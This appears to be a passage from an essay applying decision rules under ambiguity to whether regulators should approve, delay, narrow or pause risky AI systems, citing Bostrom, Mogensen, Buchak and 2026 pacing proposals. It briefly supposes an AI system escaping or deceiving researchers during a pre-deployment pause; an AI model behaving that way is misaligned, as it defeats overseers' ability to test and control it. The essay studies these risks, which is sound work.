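In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that a purely benevolent person would not choose this way. In their example, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's two urns. One urn has an even mix of black and red balls, and the other has an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more.

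Suppose a win on the unknown urn saves 12 lives, and the share of each colour in it is between 40% and 60%. If each woman judges a bet by the lowest number of lives she could expect to save herself, the unknown urn is worth $0.4 \times 12 = 4.8$ lives and the known urn is worth 5, so both choose the known urn. Because they bet on opposite colours, exactly one of them wins, and 10 people live. If both had chosen the unknown urn, one of them would still have won, and 12 people would have lived. Two governments could make the same mistake if each turned down a project for fear that it would fail, when the conditions that would ruin one project would make the other succeed.

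Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who care about their own part in events may want their lives to be meaningful, which is different from wanting the world to be better. They don't say that caring about this is always wrong. They also assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, and note that if it doesn't, preferences that depend on it already have a problem. *Better difference-making views* expresses some sympathy for this kind of caution, but objects that it gives a default option special status and may lead to general inaction, because almost anything we do could backfire.

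Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compares gifts with the same average value. One is certain to improve life by 1 unit. Another works like insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons that makes a disaster worth −100 units about one percentage point less likely. If the actual reduction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, the gift is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units. Buchak uses Hurwicz's weighted average of the best and worst cases, so anyone who puts more than half the weight on the worst case prefers the certain improvement. Someone who dislikes risk but not ambiguity prefers the insurance, because it helps where the outcome would be worst. Someone who dislikes both may choose either, depending on which aversion is stronger.

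The main objection to applying this result is that the world is already ambiguous without the gift. Suppose a precaution is certain to remove a fifth of a background risk that lies between 5% and 30%, which reduces the risk by between 1 and 6 percentage points. A donor who judges the precaution by the smallest difference it could make values it at 1 point and prefers a certain benefit of 3 points. But a donor who looks at the worst state of the world values it at 6 points, because it raises the worst-case chance of survival from 70% to 76%, and so prefers it to the certain benefit.

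Buchak is aware of this. She sets out the simple case first and says that an ambiguity-averse donor may favour a charity that hedges against ambiguity already in the world. She also leaves open whether we should think of giving as an individual or a collective act. That matters for the two women at the urns, because together they would have chosen the unknown urn.

### When nothing can be ranked

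The common model leaves out most of the possible effects of a decision about AI. Mogensen thinks that indirect effects like these make it impossible to rank even options that look very unequal. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which by one estimate saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for one sick child. Saving lives may raise or lower the future population, either change may be good or bad, and private charity may affect local politics in ways nobody can measure. If these effects outweigh the immediate ones, and the evidence supports no single set of probabilities for them, then giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better under some admissible probabilities and worse under others. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing good may then give to either charity.

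In the common model, a small uncertainty is enough to produce this result. If the danger from AI were known to be exactly 1%, proceeding would be better in every scenario, so unanimity would favour it. But in the least favourable scenario, it would be better by only 0.0004. An indirect effect that might make proceeding worse by 0.001, perhaps through some political change that no one has thought of, would leave the options unranked again.

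The obvious reply is that we should estimate all these effects as best we can and choose whatever is best on average. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) notes that the philosopher Hilary Greaves allowed that such a reply might be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Mogensen thinks a single estimate would hide how little we know. But a critic could use his own example to argue that if a rule does not imply that we should prefer saving a child's life to arranging a treat, that may be a reason to doubt the rule. Mogensen concludes only that we lack a convincing theory that takes the long run seriously, reflects how uncertain we are and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

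Anthony DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs and draws a broader conclusion from them. He thinks many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, says the expected values of our options are therefore too imprecise to compare, whether we calculate them or rely on rules of thumb, so impartial concern for others gives us no reason to prefer one option to another. It adds that other kinds of reasons may still count. A regulator who accepted the argument could choose a policy because it kept a promise to voters or avoided endangering people without their consent, but not because it was better for the world overall.

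*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* questions the argument's starting point. DiGiovanni holds that to justify preferring one option, we must argue that we would find it had the higher expected value if we could consider every consequence. But we might have indirect evidence of what someone better informed would conclude, just as a patient can have good reason to believe in a treatment she doesn't understand. The essay also mentions an objection by the philosopher Caspar Hare and others that refusing to rank options conflicts with plausible principles about deferring to those who know more.

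A case like Hare's shows the conflict. A coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds an order to proceed and which holds an order to reject, and the left-hand envelope also comes with a trivial benefit. The regulator should surely pick the left one, since each envelope has an even chance of holding either order and only the left one brings the benefit. But someone who shared her beliefs about AI and could see inside would be unable to rank the envelopes, whichever order was on the left, because a trivial benefit doesn't make up for a possible loss of 0.086. If the regulator defers to that person, she has no reason to take the benefit. This is a drawback of incomplete rankings, and it applies to Bewley's theory as well as to DiGiovanni's argument, but it doesn't settle which order she should give.

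*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises a more practical objection: no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. Whether maximality permits an option can depend on a few extreme members of the set that a slightly different line would have excluded. In the common example, rejecting is better in fewer than one combination in fifty if we spread the four values evenly over their ranges. It seems wrong for such a small share of the combinations to count for as much as all the rest.

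The regulator can answer that spreading the values evenly is itself a claim about probability for which she has no evidence. The alignment story also gives considerable weight to that corner, so she can't ignore it just because it is small. But she should ask how credible its combinations are before she lets them prevent a ranking. If she can put even a rough lower limit on the probability of the better scenarios, unanimity may favour proceeding after all.

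### The verdicts side by side

Minimax regret also compares the options inside each scenario, but it always gives a verdict, because it takes account of the size of the possible mistakes. The regulator would fall short of the better option by at most 0.086 if she proceeds and at most 0.696 if she rejects, so the rule favours proceeding. Unlike maxmin, it is sensitive to the top of the range of benefits, so anyone who can get a speculative benefit into the admissible set can increase the regret of rejecting as much as they like. The verdict doesn't depend only on such benefits, since the rule would still favour proceeding if protection were AI's only benefit. But if that protection removed exactly a fifth of the background risk, the largest regrets would be 0.086 for proceeding and 0.052 for rejecting, and the rule would favour rejecting. Another drawback is that adding a third option can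 change how minimax regret ranks the first two.

The table applies Hurwicz's rule with equal weight on the best and worst cases, but the rule would favour proceeding unless the worst case got more than about 97% of the weight. If the highest danger were 5% instead of 10%, maxmin would be the only rule in the table whose recommendation changed.

| Rule | Comparison in the common example | Verdict |
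|---|---|---|
| Outcome maximin | Catastrophe is possible either way | Tie |
| Maxmin | Proceed 0.684, reject 0.70 | Reject |
| Hurwicz's rule, equal weights | Proceed 1.08, reject 0.825 | Proceed |
| Expected utility, confidence spread evenly | Proceed 1.08, reject 0.825 | Proceed |
| Unanimity | Advantage of proceeding from −0.086 to +0.696 | No ranking |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Each option is better in some scenario | Both permitted |
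| Inertia, or worst difference made, if the default is a world without the system | Proceeding could lose 0.086 | Reject |
| Inertia, or worst difference made, if the default is continued development | Rejecting could lose 0.696 | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret 0.086 if proceeding, 0.696 if rejecting | Proceed |

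## Delay, limited use and other middle options

Under all these rules, the regulator has only two options, but real regulators have more. They can allow an AI system only for some purposes, wait until it is safer, or let its developer test it before they decide. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic recently suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

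### Using AI only for protection

Suppose the regulator licenses a system for a few protective jobs, such as designing vaccines and repairing faulty software, and forbids every other use. Such a system would probably be safer than a general one but also less useful. Let its danger run from 0 to 0.01, its offset from 0.1 to 0.4 and its benefit from 0 to 0.1. At worst, it is worth

$$0.99 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.30) \times 1 \approx 0.723.$$

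| Option | AI danger | Offset | Benefit | Worst case | Average, confidence spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | none | none | none | 0.700 | 0.825 |
| Narrow protective use | 0 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.91 |
| Proceed | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.684 | 1.08 |

Under maxmin, narrow use is now the best option. A Bayesian who spreads her confidence evenly still proceeds with the general system, because she gives weight to the large benefits that only it might bring.

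Narrow use also makes the general system harder to justify. When the only alternative was to reject the system, maxmin allowed a danger of up to 7.9%. To beat narrow use, at 0.723, the general system's danger has to be below about 4.9%, so evidence that ruled out a danger above 5% would no longer be quite enough.

Unanimity still doesn't rank narrow use above rejecting the system. If the background risk is only 5% and the system removes a tenth of it, people gain half a percentage point of safety. But the system itself may add a full point of risk, which would leave them worse off by about 0.005. For unanimity to favour narrow use, it would be enough to be sure that the background risk is at least 9.2%, or that the system would improve life by half a percent.

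Under maxmin, the case for narrow use depends on a guaranteed reduction in other risks. If the system has a danger of 1% and no guaranteed benefit, it must be certain to remove at least 2.4% of a 30% background risk, but a narrow system may address only a small part of that risk. On the forecasting tournament's figures for catastrophe, an AI that halved the danger from natural pathogens and did nothing else would lower the total risk by about half a percentage point, so it would be worth having only if its own danger were below about 0.5%. A system that also countered engineered pathogens could do much more good, but it would need the knowledge that makes such systems dangerous. If users could repurpose it and its danger might exceed 4.1%, maxmin would again reject it.

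### Hedging

A coin toss removed the ambiguity from bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn. Could the regulator hedge in the same way, by tossing a coin to decide whether to proceed or reject?

In the common example, she would gain nothing. Both options are at their worst when the background risk is 30%, so the coin toss is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.684 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.70 = 0.692$$

at worst, which is less than she gets by simply rejecting. The coin helped with the urn because a mix of balls that was bad for black was good for red. A hedge needs options that fail in different scenarios.

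The example with two scenarios has this feature. Proceeding was worth 0.864 in the safe world and 0.931 in the dangerous one, while rejecting was worth 0.95 and 0.70. If the regulator proceeds with 79% probability, her expected value is about 0.882 in either world, which is better than the 0.864 that always proceeding guarantees. But the probability has to be about right, because a fair coin would guarantee her only 0.815.

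Even with a well-chosen lottery, if the result is to reject, she is left with an option whose worst-case value is only 0.70, and she has a reason to draw again. She also cannot spread the risk by letting half the world's countries proceed, because a catastrophe that began in one of them could reach the rest.

A more practical hedge would protect people in the scenario where rejecting AI does badly. Suppose she rejects AI but pays for vaccine stockpiles and arms control. If this lowers the value of life by 1% and is certain to remove a tenth of the background risk, its worst case is also 0.723. She should therefore compare the narrow AI system with ordinary precautions as well as with doing nothing.

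### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting, another middle option, gives researchers time to make AI safer but leaves the world exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Bostrom cites a very simple model of this trade-off by Damon Binder (2021), in which the best time to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard.

The rule follows from comparing the gain and loss from a slightly longer wait. Let $h$ be the yearly background hazard and $k$ the proportional rate at which the AI danger falls. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch at a rate of $kp$, but the world might not survive to launch anything, which costs $h(1-p)$. She should wait while the gain is larger, and launch when the danger reaches

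$$p = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

If the danger falls by a tenth each year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, she launches when the danger is just under 1%. Starting from 10%, that takes about 22 years. A leader who fears for his own country's survival might put the hazard at 1% a year, and would then launch when the danger is almost 9%. If a safety technique lowered the danger from 12% to 8%, he would launch, even though the rest of humanity would still be better off waiting.

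Under maxmin, the regulator would assume the highest background hazard, the highest starting danger and the slowest safety progress. The assumption about safety progress matters most, because if the evidence doesn't rule out that researchers will make no progress at all, she can't count on the delay making AI any safer.

The common model gives the same result. Suppose a delay reduces AI's protection by a tenth, so that the lowest offset falls from 0.2 to 0.18. If the danger could still be as high as 10% after the delay, launching later is worth $0.90 \times 0.754 \approx 0.679$ at worst, less than launching now or never launching. But if the delay is sure to bring the highest danger down to 7%, launching later is worth 0.701 at worst, slightly more than never launching.

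She could also commit to launching only if evidence rules out a danger above 7%, and to rejecting otherwise. Her guarantee then never falls below 0.70, provided the evidence is sound. Maxmin, applied before the evidence comes in, ranks this policy no higher than permanent rejection, because the evidence might never rule out that danger. This seems to be a fault in the rule, since the conditional policy has a chance of a better outcome.

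### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 97% cutoff compared launching immediately with never launching. His timing model uses the same death rates, about 2.5% a year before a successful launch ($m_0$) and 0.07% after it ($m_1$). It adds a starting danger ($p_0$) that safety work reduces by a fixed proportion each year. The delay that gives people alive today the most years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1},$$

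or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the delays in years for a range of values.

| Starting danger | Danger falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| **Launch once danger is below** | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

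In the 50% row, the longest wait comes at a moderate rate of safety progress. If safety improves very fast, the work is soon done and the wait is short. If it improves very slowly, people would die of old age while waiting for a small reduction in danger, so under the model it is better to take the risk now.

When the danger falls by a tenth each year, the launch in Bostrom's model happens once the danger reaches 19%, whereas under Binder's rule it happened only once the danger was below 1%. The calculations have almost the same form, but Binder's rule counts only the hazard to humanity's survival, while Bostrom's model counts every ordinary death. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whether they give priority to saving people alive today or to humanity's survival.

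The best delay also depends on how much longer people would live. Suppose the starting danger is 50% and superintelligence would raise life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, rather than to 1,400. If the danger falls 10% a year, the best delay is then about 19 years instead of 9.4. If it falls 1% a year, the best delay is about 74 years instead of zero, and by then more than four fifths of the people alive today would be dead. A regulator who assumes the worst case only for safety progress will therefore launch at once, but if she also assumes the worst case for the benefit, she will wait about 74 years.

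To make the model more realistic, Bostrom adds a 3% discount rate, which makes distant years count for less and lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 11 years. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay instead, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

He also expects safety progress to speed up once the system exists, because until then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. If the system could escape or deceive them during the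 pause, the danger would begin before deployment.

In another version, tests help determine the launch date. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its danger, so repeated tests tend to expose a terrible system. They are much less useful for telling apart the dangers in the common example. A system with a danger of 10% would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, compared with 95% for a danger of 1%. Five passes should reassure a Bayesian a little, but they don't rule out a danger of 10%, so the maxmin verdict stays the same.

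Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to secret programmes or, if the pause exempts national security, to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Enforcing the pause might require a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban.

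He considers it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing, because the pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. Governments could impose longer pauses, but these would carry more risk of the harms he lists. He doesn't estimate how likely these harms are, so his list gives a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show how much harm to expect from one.

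### Pausing when growth is at stake

In Jones's model, a planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI that makes the economy grow, but she cannot wait for it to become safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to wait and assumes 2% growth whenever the AI is off. In one example, the AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

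The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer. Even then, the planner must discount the future lightly or the pause must achieve the larger reduction. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% at best and lowers it by around 0.4% in other cases.

The planners who are more averse to risk gain less from making AI safer because they would use it for fewer years, and a lower yearly risk matters much less over a short period. With these growth and risk figures, under Jones's original formula, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for about 80 years, and one with a risk aversion of 2 would run it for about five.

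Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. In some cases where the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause is five years, which lowers the risk to 0.6%, or 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. The original table showed no worthwhile pause for planners whose utility flattens quickly. In August 2025, Houlden explained in a correction that the code had sometimes stopped at a local optimum, one that is better than similar choices but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases, so the original table seems to understate the case for waiting.

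### Learning before the harm is irreversible

Waiting can also help people learn how dangerous AI is, even if it doesn't make AI any safer. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns as time passes, because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming.

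In the paper's main example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. If the disaster happened, half the industries that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year.

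At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay sacrifices little when so much of the benefit lies in the future. This holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

This planner uses ordinary expected value, with no maxmin rule or aversion to risk. She waits because she can adopt later but may be unable to undo adoption, so the argument should appeal even to people who reject every worst-case rule. But it assumes that learning happens whether or not anyone adopts the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Twenty safe years with weaker AI systems would also be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe if only a much more powerful system could cause one.

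Developers may learn more than regulators and may not share what they learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will discover about a technology's harms and benefits. She wants the rules that do best in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. They prove that a fixed fee with a hard limit on development meets this goal.

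The fee doesn't rise as development continues, so it gives the developer no reason to stop too early. If the developer learns something alarming enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit deals with cases where the developer's estimate of the danger falls, but not far enough for the regulator. Suppose the benefit is 0.05 and there is no background risk, so the regulator accepts a danger of up to 4.8%. A developer that bears only half the loss from a catastrophe would accept up to 9.1%. If tests lower its estimate from 10% to 8%, it will go ahead, though the regulator would refuse on the same evidence.

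Without a limit, the worst case is a long run of uneventful development in which the developer becomes just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then grow without bound. If the regulator is also learning, she should raise or lower the limit as her view of the danger changes.

The regulator in this model assumes the worst only about the developer's learning. She and the developer start with the same known probability that the technology is harmful, and she uses it to set the limit on development. A regulator who couldn't decide whether that probability was 1% or 10% would learn from the theorem what form the rules should take, but not how much development to allow.

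In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also let developers disagree about the risks. A tax equal to the expected harm then fails because the regulator can't observe what each developer believes. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to release a system or test it under controlled conditions, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This resembles the conditional policy in the common model, and it also depends on being able to withdraw the system after a bad result.

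### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, and Willison notes that they include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

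The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the open letter from frontier lab employees didn't ask anyone to stop or pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi likewise reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination, and would go somewhat further. The distinction matters for the calculation because a pause immediately gives up some of the protection AI offers against other risks, whereas preparing for one gives up very little until a pause begins.

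In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more generally that governments should keep their options open. They consider the case for this overwhelming for anyone who believes transformative AI is possible, partly because technology often advances faster than the law. In the common model, an extra option can't lower the best guarantee available unless creating it does some harm. But it raises that guarantee only if the time it provides is sure to be useful.

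The obvious objection to delay is competition. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that many leading AI developers now think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause by one company, and it is the signatories' reason for asking governments to act together. But the same problem arises between countries, since one might cheat while the others wait.

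The two sides are pessimistic about different things. Supporters of pacing assume the worst about the danger from AI, but also assume that researchers will use the extra time well. Critics who stress competition assume the worst about leakage, expecting rivals to carry on regardless. Those who warn about the side effects of a pause assume the worst about its enforcement and duration. Bostrom does this too, although he calculates delays by assuming that safety work makes steady progress and, in most cases, that a successful launch lets people live for 1,400 years.

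If a regulator assumes the worst about both the danger and safety progress, delay alone is worth only 0.679, less than either proceeding or rejecting. She can do better by delaying the general system while licensing narrow protective uses, which the letter doesn't ask anyone to give up. If the general system never becomes safe enough to launch, narrow use still guarantees 0.723. That advantage over rejecting would disappear if enforcing the delay had more than about a 3% chance of producing a tyranny as bad as extinction.
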